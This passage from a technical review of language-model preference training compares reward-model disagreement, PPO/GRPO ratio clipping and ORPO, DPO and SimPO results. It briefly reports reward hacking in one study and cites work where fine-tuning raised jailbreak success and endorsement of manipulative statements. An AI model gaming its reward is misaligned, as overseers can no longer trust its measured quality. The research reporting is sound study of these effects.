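| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number, and the cautious score is the value at the bottom 1% of that range. If one set of judges would like a response and the other would reject it, the range is wide and the cautious score is therefore low. A second version of the model reached 20.3%. These figures describe the reward models' choices, and chatbots trained with those models might behave differently.

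### What labels reveal about disagreement

Disagreement is common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with several human labels per pair and found that judges' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so judges' errors cannot explain most of them.

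Their reward models show some of the expected shrinkage. On pairs where the judges agreed, the model's average probability for its preferred response was 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on every label. But this probability was about as high on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every label. The theory describes the best fit when the pooled probabilities are known, whereas a trained reward model also has to predict which new pairs will divide people, which these models failed to do.

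A label without a judge's name also hides the kind of disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. Three different situations can all produce an even split:

| Behind the even split | The same judge chooses the same response twice | Judges pick "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge wavers | 50% | Never |
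| Half firmly prefer W and half firmly prefer L | 100% | Never |
| Nobody has a preference but all must choose | 50% | Always |

Asking the same judge twice identifies the lasting disagreement between people. The variance of this disagreement is twice the difference between the rate at which two different judges disagree and the rate at which one judge disagrees with their own earlier choice. Letting judges abstain identifies the missing preferences. Telling all three situations apart requires both methods. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument for offering judges a third option when groups differ in hidden ways.

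These results suggest that being certain about any single pair takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues used synthetic data with 512 anonymous labels per pair in their experiments, while most real datasets have one label per pair. Their method also assumes that a judge's second answer is independent of the first, given the judge's own preferences. This assumption fails if the judge remembers the first answer.

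Shirali and colleagues give an approximate correction that needs less information. If the dataset records which labels came from the same person, even on different pairs, they can estimate how much reward differences vary between people. Their modified DPO loss uses this variance to correct for the sigmoid's curvature.

They also found a loss that recovers the average reward exactly. It requires a label from every type of judge on each pair, and uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For the judges at 99% and 60%, both choose W with probability 0.594 and both choose L with probability 0.004. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 5.0, which is the sum of the two judges' log-odds and so twice their average.

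The drawback is that 40% of the labelled pairs in this example go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of judge, no loss of this kind can use the pairs on which judges disagree and still be exact. With three simulated types and a Llama-3-8B model, the loss raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the method needed many more labels than ordinary DPO.

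### Odds within pairs and odds of a behaviour

Noncollapsibility is not an argument against ORPO's log-odds contrast, because ORPO calculates an odds ratio for each pair, turns it into a loss, and averages the losses. It never averages likelihoods over pairs before taking the odds. Switching from log-odds to a log-ratio of likelihoods also doesn't help with varied judges, because the labels already mix their preferences.

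It does matter when describing how training changed a behaviour that occurs on many prompts or in many phrasings. If apologies rise from 10% to 50% on coding questions and from 50% to 90% on complaints, the figures are the same as in the medical table. The odds ratio is 9 for each kind of prompt, but 5.44 overall if the two kinds are equally common.

Adding up phrasings has the opposite effect, making the overall odds ratio larger than the separate ones. Suppose a model has two ways of apologising and training doubles the probability of each from 0.2 to 0.4. The odds ratio is 2.67 for each phrasing, but the total probability of an apology rises from 0.4 to 0.8, an odds ratio of 6. If the same total were split among thousands of rare phrasings that all doubled, each separate odds ratio would be about 2 and the overall one would still be 6. The risk ratio is 2 in every case. A log-odds calculation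 on individual responses therefore cannot show how the odds of the whole behaviour changed.

### Modelling judges, averaging probabilities or reporting both

The main remedies give different answers for the judges who prefer W with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6:

| Approach | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the labels | Log-odds of 1.36 | Labels only |
| Model each judge and average the log-odds | Log-odds of 2.50 | Judges' identities and enough labels from each |
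| Model each judge and average the probabilities | 79.5% for an equal mix | The same, and the intended mix of people |
| Report both levels | 99% and 60% separately, 79.5% together | Labels sorted by group |

**Modelling the judge** is the way to learn about individual preferences or sensitivities, as OSCAR does. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of judge, averaging the rewards and relabelling the dataset before running DPO. But adding parameters is not always enough. Liu and colleagues show that if every judge and every competing model belongs to one of two families, favouritism can exactly offset a difference in quality. Verdicts from a judge outside both families would separate favouritism from quality. Xing proves that labels alone cannot separate reward from attention and default habits. Response times may help, since in the experiment with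 rotated bars they held 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits in the choice.

A developer who doesn't know which judge gave each label can still model how the judges vary. *MixDPO* (2026) treats the sensitivity β as a random quantity and learns its distribution. If β is always positive, this distribution can represent judges who differ in how strongly they prefer a response, but not judges who prefer opposite responses. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also fits a scale to preference data, but does not assume that the scale measures noise in the labels, because judges can legitimately disagree.

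**Averaging probabilities** estimates the preference across a population. Daniel and colleagues describe the medical version, which predicts each person's probability with and without treatment, averages each set, then calculates the odds ratio from the two averages. For preferences, weighting the average can correct for an unrepresentative set of judges. If only one in ten of the intended users resembles the judges at 99%, the average falls from 79.5% to 64%. Averaging cannot recover the individual log-odds, so averaging over display orders underestimates a judge's sensitivity.

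IPO's targets average in the same way. With two responses and β = 0.1, the targets are 4.9 and 1.0 for the two kinds of judge and 2.95 for their pooled labels. But a model trained with IPO would still leave out the grant information, because IPO's targets also depend on how often people prefer a response, not how strongly.

**Reporting both levels** avoids having to decide which average is right, and it can change what a developer does next. Saravanan and colleagues distinguish three responses to a pair that divides judges. If judges waver, more labels will give a steadier average. If they hold firm and opposite preferences, the developer can personalise the model. If many would rather not choose, asking for more information is better than training on the forced answer.

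## Limiting updates by probability ratio in reinforcement learning

Pairwise losses use probability ratios or their logarithms to score a pair, while reinforcement learning uses a raw ratio to limit how far each update moves a token's probability. The token's starting probability matters here too, because a 20% relative change is a tiny amount of probability for a rare token and a large amount for a common one.

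### How PPO and GRPO clip the ratio

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), was long the usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. Training runs in rounds:

1. The current model, called the old model below, writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the responses.
3. The algorithm gives each token an advantage, A, which is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse.
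4. Several gradient steps on the batch raise tokens with positive advantages and lower those with negative ones. The updated model then becomes the old model for the next round.

PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that advantage.

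If a token has probability p_old under the old model and p under the model in training, the ratio is ρ = p/p_old. Both algorithms maximise the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearer end. The usual ε is 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops receiving upward pushes once ρ passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops receiving downward pushes once ρ falls below 0.8.

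Every ratio is 1 at the start of a round, so the clip has no effect on the first gradient step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself. On later steps, gradients from other tokens can still push a token's ratio past the clipping limit.

Clipping the logarithm of the ratio would affect the same tokens, because a limit of 1.2 on the ratio is equivalent to a limit of about 0.18 on its logarithm. The baseline effect comes from measuring changes as proportions.

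### What a 20% limit allows

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, compares two tokens with positive advantages. The first starts at a probability of 0.01, and the loss stops pushing its probability up once it passes 0.012. The second starts at 0.9, so its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limit is also out of reach for any other token that starts above 0.83, because a probability ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the starting probability.

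*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100, which is far beyond the limit, but adds less than one percentage point. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is within the limit because the ratio is 0.81, even though the probability drops by 19 points.

A trust region is the set of models close enough to the old model that the old model's responses remain a reliable guide. Qi and colleagues measure closeness by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens. This equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old model. PPO in effect estimates this average from a single draw. The rare token in the example has a |ρ − 1| of 99, but the old model draws it only once in 10,000 times, so it adds 0.005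 to the total variation.

Qi and colleagues usually track only the change in the sampled token's probability for speed. This change can't exceed the total variation. Also tracking the 20 most likely tokens gave similar results.

In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how far one token's probability could move if the whole distribution stayed within a given divergence of the old one. If the limit is a total variation of δ, the ratio can range over 1 ± δ/p_old, so the probability can change by up to δ in either direction. Their experiments use a KL divergence, for which they find the limits numerically.

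| Old probability | Ratio within 20% | Total variation of 0.15 | KL divergence of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.15 | Almost 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 | Almost 0 to 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to almost 1 |

The threshold, as well as the measure, affects which updates are blocked. After the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a total-variation limit of 0.15 blocks updates that would lower the probability further, while a limit of 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger runs, still allows them.

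Limiting the odds ratio to a 20% change would not help rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 could still rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 could rise only to 0.915.

Ratio limits slow the growth of a rare token's probability but do not stop it, because they reset each round. A token whose probability grew by 20% a round would go from 0.01 to over 0.5 in 22 rounds. But training directly changes a rare token's probability only when the old model generates that token, which may not happen every round.

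### Evidence that clipping slows learning

In the first GRPO runs that *DAPO* describes, the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) quickly collapsed, and its responses to some prompts became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit on the probability ratio had an average probability below 0.2. Raising that limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher, although it only lets a token with probability 0.01 rise to 0.0128. The score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36% to 38%. This was one of several successive changes that together raised the score from 30% to 50%, so the two-point gain is weak evidence by itself.

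Qi and colleagues isolated rare tokens more directly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using GRPO with the raised limit as the baseline, and removed the limits for tokens with an old probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, but the result depended on which limit they removed:

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Upper only | High entropy, little gain in speed |
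| Lower only | Much faster at first, then a decline as entropy collapsed |
| Both | Fast and stable |

The lower limit restricts how much an update can reduce the probability of rare tokens in failed responses. Removing it sped up training more than removing the upper limit did, so the slow increase in the probability of rare tokens in successful responses was only part of what slowed training.

In larger tests with 8- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models, the total-variation limit gave faster and more stable training than GRPO with the raised limit, which collapsed in one of the five settings.

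Li and colleagues compared their limits with GRPO's on four models. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on three mathematics competitions. The "mixed" version keeps BandPO's wide limits for rare tokens but gives likely tokens the looser limits of the raised-limit method.

| Model | GRPO | Raised upper limit | Mixed | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.4 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
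| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 |

BandPO did best on all four models, but wider limits for rare tokens explain only part of the gain. In the mixed version, they added 2.2 and 0.6 points over the raised limit on the two larger models and nothing on the two smaller ones. The rest of the gain came from restraining likely tokens more tightly. The divergence limit also mattered. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO scored 20.4 with a limit of 0.03 and 20.3 with a limit of 0.10, no better than the raised ratio limit.

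In the 3-billion-parameter runs with fixed limits, tokens with probability below 0.2 that hit the upper limit made up about 20% of all clipped tokens, and 60% early in ordinary GRPO training. With BandPO, that share was almost zero, and entropy ended near 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO.

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces the clip with a gradual penalty:

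ρA − λ(ρ − 1)².

The average of (ρ − 1)² over the old model's tokens is the variance of the ratio, which is also the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues added this divergence to DPO's penalty, but here it is measured per token and against the old model. The penalty changes the advantage in the gradient from A to A − 2λ(ρ − 1). With A = 1 and λ = 0.04, the value in the experiments, the upward push shrinks to zero at a ratio of 13.5, so a token at 0.01 could reach 0.135. Beyond that ratio the gradient pushes the probability back down, and it would push strongly against a hundredfold rise. The method is therefore much more lenient than a 20% clip but still depends on the raw ratio.

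Its results were mixed. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | GRPO with raised limit | Penalty, new responses only | Penalty, reusing older responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| openPangu, 1 billion | 28.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| openPangu, 7 billion | 57.5 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 30.9 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

When training used only new responses, the penalty performed about as well as the raised limit or worse. The one large gain came when training reused older responses, so it is better evidence that the penalty helps a model learn from old data than that clipping holds back rare tokens.

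### The case for restraining rare tokens

A rare token can also have too much influence. Because the softmax saturates, an update changes the logits of rare tokens far more than those of near-certain ones, which barely move. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions, the gradient from a single token with probability p scales with 1 − p throughout the network, not just at the logits.

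Researchers measured how updates changed token probabilities while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles. Updating only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating those likely tokens directly. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more likely.

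Their simplest remedy multiplies each token's advantage by 0.3p + 0.7, where p is the token's probability, which cuts the weight of the rarest tokens by 30%. This improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on the puzzles by a relative 36%. On two mathematics datasets, a weaker version of the correction raised average accuracy by only about one point.

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) cites work that attributes instability mainly to tokens with low probability and low entropy, meaning unlikely choices at points where the model gave most of the probability to a few other tokens. A limit based only on the token's probability would treat these the same as unlikely choices at points where many continuations were plausible.

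*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) convincingly explains why both loosening and tightening the limit have helped. The variance of the ratio grows roughly as (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability, so rare tokens reach a fixed limit sooner. With few gradient steps per round, most ratios stay near 1, so clipping is rare and rare tokens dominate the update. With many steps, clipping removes rare tokens and likely ones dominate. The researchers saw this reversal when they tracked gradients in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues took 2 steps per round, whereas *DAPO* and a study that favoured uncertain tokens both took 16.

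Likely tokens can also cause instability. Qi and colleagues started with a method that had no limits on updates and found that they could prevent collapse by blocking updates that further lowered the probability of tokens that had already lost at least 0.5 in probability. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. An ordinary 20% ratio limit would also block them, because a token that loses 0.5 has lost at least half its probability. The experiment is therefore evidence that such large falls are dangerous, but it doesn't show that ratio clipping permits them.

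### What carries over to pairwise losses

A log-ratio contrast also measures proportional change, but training is designed to increase it rather than keep it within limits. Raising the probability of one token of W from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold rise that a clip would cut off, adds 4.6 to DPO's log-ratio margin, while raising another's from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.7. DPO has no clip to loosen, so these experiments give no direct reason to change its contrast.

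The ratios also differ in what they compare. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) contrasts limits measured from the previous step's model with DPO's use of a fixed reference model. DPO's ratio also covers a whole response rather than a single token. If each of 100 tokens becomes 2% more likely, every token is well within a 20% limit, but the response becomes 7.2 times as likely.

Limits on each token's probability ratio also don't account for which positions matter most. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues for tighter limits on early tokens, because a change there affects everything the model writes afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the opening of a refusal, although DPO gives no special weight to early tokens.

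The responses also come from different sources. PPO and GRPO train only on tokens that the old model has just generated. A fixed preference dataset can contain tokens that the model would almost never generate, and DPO adjusts their probabilities every time the pair containing them appears.

Most of these experiments also reward only answers that a program can check. A rare token that often leads to correct answers is then worth reinforcing, but a learned reward can favour a rare response by mistake. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests with a learned reward model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a reward of 51 after 150 steps with the total-variation limit, compared with 37 for GRPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. By step 450 the rewards had risen to 70 and 45, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval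 2. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward model. With a learned reward, faster learning therefore makes it more important to use a separate measure of quality to decide when to stop training.

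## Testing whether the contrast changed behaviour

The case for comparing responses by odds began with the benchmark results in Hong and colleagues' 2024 paper introducing ORPO. ORPO matched or beat DPO in most of their comparisons. But the two methods differ in several ways besides the contrast, and later experiments have shown that some of those differences can change the result by ten points or more.

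### ORPO's original results against DPO

Hong and colleagues trained OPT models of three sizes on two preference datasets. They then used a separate reward model to score the models' answers to test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that ORPO won against DPO.

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

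ORPO did worse than DPO or about the same on the two smaller models and better on the largest.

*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* tested larger models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 6.35% with ORPO and 0.78% with DPO. Llama-2 7B scored 9.44% with ORPO, while the DPO version produced text that could not be evaluated. The paper counts this failure in ORPO's favour, but other teams have trained models of this size successfully with DPO, so an unsuitable set-up is a likelier explanation than a weakness in DPO. One of those models, Zephyr β, scored 10.99%, and ORPO scored 11.33% on the same base model, Mistral 7B. The standard errors are about one point, so this difference is too small to show which model is better. Switching to a cleaner version of the dataset raised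 ORPO's score to 12.20%, a larger gain than its lead over Zephyr.

At least five things differed between the ORPO and DPO runs:

| | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A term in the loss | A separate stage beforehand |
| Scale, β | 1 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood | Length-normalised | Whole response |
| Reference model | No | Yes |
| Contrast | Log-odds | Log-ratio |

For a 250-token response, a β of 0.1 on the whole-response likelihood corresponds to a β of 25 on the length-normalised likelihood. Gorbatovski and colleagues later tuned DPO on UltraFeedback with three models and found that the best values of β were between 0.003 and 0.01.

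### Putting the methods on an equal footing

In an ICML 2026 study, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, each with a separate fine-tuning stage and a scale parameter β. To separate the fine-tuning stage in ORPO and ASFT, they removed the fine-tuning term from the loss.

Their main tests used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned these on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained them on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained the smaller Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, and Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. For most methods they tried at least six values of β, each with up to four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

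A preliminary experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model separated the effect of the fine-tuning stage from that of the fine-tuning term. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning term in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | Yes | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | No | 24.1% | 16.4% |

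DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model, scored 23.4%, level with the version of ORPO that has a separate fine-tuning stage and no extra term. DPO was slightly ahead on the ordinary win rate (20.0% to 17.8%) and on ArenaHard (17.5% to 15.3%). The original form of ORPO scored 14.8%, although it uses the same contrast as the other version, so comparing DPO with the original alone would make log-odds look much worse than a log-ratio.

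The separate stage did not help by itself, since ORPO scored 13.4% when the fine-tuning term stayed in the loss. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a fine-tuning term to length-normalised DPO lowered the win rate, by 4.4 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by about one point with a Llama model as the judge. But in experiments by Razin and colleagues, the same kind of term stopped refusals of unsafe requests from falling sharply. Removing it to raise the win rate may therefore make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests, which the win rate does not measure.

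The 3.5 points that ORPO later gained from tuning β are also several times the gap between ORPO and DPO in this experiment.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of W and L. A pointwise loss has separate terms that raise W's score and lower L's. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. The other four methods are ASFT and three that use DPO's log-ratio to the reference model, called APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

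| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three settings | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% |
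| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, and no other split gives the first group as large an advantage. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. Cal-DPO is counted as pointwise, but its loss also contains a pairwise term, so the two groups are not completely distinct.

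The score had no consistent effect. ORPO's best result was 0.7 points above the average of the other pairwise methods, while ASFT, the other method based on log-odds, was 2.4 points below the average of the other pointwise methods. Of the pairwise methods, ORPO had the highest single result but the lowest average across the three settings, and its results varied most between settings. Picking the best of several runs on the benchmark itself favours a method with variable results, so ORPO's first place is weak evidence that using log-odds helps.

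Mistral 7B showed the same separation between pairwise and pointwise methods. IPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, with 24.5%, and SimPO on ArenaHard, with 22.3%. In the other settings, the separation was weaker or absent:

- With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all eight methods scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2.
- On summaries, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and ASFT won 87%.
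- On mathematics, the two groups overlapped with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise methods 30.8% to 31.0%. DPO and ORPO both scored 32.8%.

The mathematics results matter because a program checks the answers, so they do not depend on a language model's taste.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning data. With 10% of UltraChat, every method reached at least 95% of its full-dataset score. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did better than the other methods. The reference model may therefore matter more than the contrast when there is little fine-tuning data.

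*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) also found small differences between losses, in 100 training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five for each of 20 losses. ORPO came first on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a lead of 4.1 points, but the p-value of 0.013 missed the threshold of 0.0026, which allows for the number of comparisons. The paper concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point and that ordinary DPO is a safe choice. That is reasonable advice about average accuracy, but missing a strict threshold with five runs per loss does not show that the difference is zero.

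### The prompt-bias explanation

To explain the advantage of pairwise losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues look at the average score a model gives to the responses to a prompt. This average can be higher for some prompts than for others, which they call prompt bias. Prompt bias has no bearing on which response to a prompt is better.

If one adds the same amount to the scores of W and L, a pairwise loss does not change, so it gives the model no direct reason to alter the average. A pointwise loss usually does. For ASFT with β = 1, the rate at which the loss changes when both scores rise together is

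p(W) + p(L) − 1.

When the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.3, their sum minus one is −0.1, so the loss falls if both scores rise. When they are 0.9 and 0.8, it is +0.7, so the loss falls if both scores fall. Either change can leave the responses in the same order.

The hypothesis is that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity on these shifts, leaving less for pairs that are hard to rank. If so, the gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for both on an easy task and too little for either on a very hard one.

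They tested this with a very small neural network that scored artificial responses. In one version of the data, half of the prompts had 0.9 added to the quality of both responses. Without this bias, all the losses gave the same accuracy. With it, pointwise losses removed more of the bias but ranked fewer pairs correctly when the network had three hidden units. The gap disappeared with more than four hidden units. In the real 8-billion-parameter model, too, more of the variation in scores lay between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

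This is good evidence that the mechanism can occur, but weaker evidence that it explains the benchmark results, because the study does not measure difficulty separately. The study treats UltraFeedback as too hard for the 3-billion-parameter model and summarisation as too easy, and its evidence in both cases is mainly that the gap was small.

The account also does not establish whether log-odds and log-ratios lead to different behaviour. The small network uses abstract scores, so DPO, SimPO and ORPO become the same method in that experiment. In a language model, adding the same amount to two responses' log-odds changes their log-ratio. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.3. Adding 1 to both log-odds raises the likelihoods to 0.80 and 0.54, which leaves ORPO's margin unchanged but cuts the log-ratio from 0.69 to 0.40 and so increases SimPO's loss. Two pairwise methods could therefore have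 equal win rates but give likely responses different probabilities.

### ORPO against SimPO

The closest published comparison of the two contrasts is between ORPO and SimPO in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Both methods use length-normalised likelihoods and no reference model, and in this study neither has a fine-tuning term. SimPO still has the target γ, which ORPO lacks.

| Test | ORPO | SimPO |
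|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2, best setting | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | 25.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama 8B, ArenaHard | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama 8B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3B, summaries | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 29.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | 32.8% | 31.5% |

Neither ORPO nor SimPO is consistently better on chat, and ORPO has a small lead on mathematics. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the standard tuning search covered 24 combinations of β and learning rate for ORPO but seven for SimPO, which had a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β. On mathematics, SimPO had the wider search, so extra tuning does not explain ORPO's lead there.

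The best settings on mathematics make it hard to attribute that lead to odds. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the best β was 0.005 for ORPO and 20 for SimPO. At β = 0.005, even a log-odds difference of 5 gives a scaled margin of only 0.025, so the loss factor stays near 0.5 and pairs already in the right order still get substantial weight in training. At β = 20 with SimPO's best γ of 1, a log-ratio of 0.5 gives a margin of 9 and a loss factor of about 0.0001, so such pairs get almost no weight. The two runs differ at least as much in which pairs they train on as in their slopes.

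When researchers run the methods in their original forms, the gap can be large. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on pairs of its own responses. SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.0%, DPO reached 38.0%, and ORPO stayed at 22.9%, the same as before training. This version of ORPO included a fine-tuning term and lacked the tuned β used in the later study. The starting model and data also differed, so comparing the two studies does not show how much each change matters. But the gap was 25 points in this study and less than a point in the later one, which is a strong reason not to attribute the larger gap to the odds.

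*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) places ORPO and SimPO in the same class of equivalent methods, defining equivalence as producing the same preference order. They meet this definition because both scores rise with the length-normalised likelihood. The paper also calls methods in one class algebraically identical, which is wrong for this pair. At likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, the unscaled margin is 1.25 for ORPO and 0.69 for SimPO, and the slopes also differ, so training may not produce the same model even though the preference order is the same.

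### Behaviours that a win rate can miss

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a model that does something harmful in one answer out of 1,000 has a 45% chance of never doing it during the test. Suppose training makes the behaviour ten times as common, so that it appears in 1% of answers. Even if the judge preferred all the affected answers before training and rejects them afterwards, the win rate falls by at most 0.9 points. That is less than the standard errors of the ordinary win rates in the 8-billion-parameter tests, which were about 1.3 points.

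The judge can also reward the change, so a model may win more comparisons because it stops asking clarifying questions or sounds more certain than it should.

Hong and colleagues measured one property besides quality, the similarity between a model's answers to the same question. They sampled five answers to each of 160 questions. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO, so the ORPO model's answers varied less. For Llama-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89, but the DPO version wrote unusable text. The ORPO and DPO runs also differed in all five ways listed earlier.

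Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied side effects more directly in *Objective Matters*. They fine-tuned chat models with six objectives on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics, and then tried five jailbreaks on them. After mathematics training, the jailbreaks succeeded on average 6.8% of the time with ORPO and 9.1% with DPO, with margins of error of about one percentage point. On the other three datasets, the two success rates were too close to tell apart. After long training, DPO models also became more likely to endorse narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements, while ORPO models showed no significant change.

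The ORPO loss printed in the paper contains no odds, so this result may not be evidence that odds affect behaviour. The loss uses the same difference in log-likelihoods as the paper's DPO loss and adds a fine-tuning term. If the code matches the formulas, the study compared a log-ratio with that term to a log-ratio without it. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the term may keep the model anchored. They also used one learning rate for every objective, so some methods may have moved the model further from its starting point than others. The study does show that changing the objective can affect behaviour outside the training task, so such behaviour is worth measuring when testing a contrast.

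### A proposed test

None of these studies changes only the contrast and then measures specific behaviours. The design proposed below would do so. The numbers in its examples are invented.

**1. Change only the contrast.** Start two groups of runs from the same fine-tuned model and give them the same pairs in the same order. Both use length-normalised likelihoods, with no reference model, fine-tuning term or target γ. The two losses are

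−log σ( a · ( log G(W) − log G(L) ) )

−log σ( b · ( log-odds of G(W) − log-odds of G(L) ) ).

There is little point in running the test with whole-response likelihoods on long answers, because the two margins would be almost identical.

**2. Match the slopes.** The slope is a for the log-ratio and b/(1 − G) for log-odds. If G* is the median length-normalised likelihood in the training data, setting b = a(1 − G*) makes the slopes equal there. With G* = 0.6 and a = 2, b is 0.8:

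| Length-normalised likelihood | Log-ratio slope | Log-odds slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 16 |

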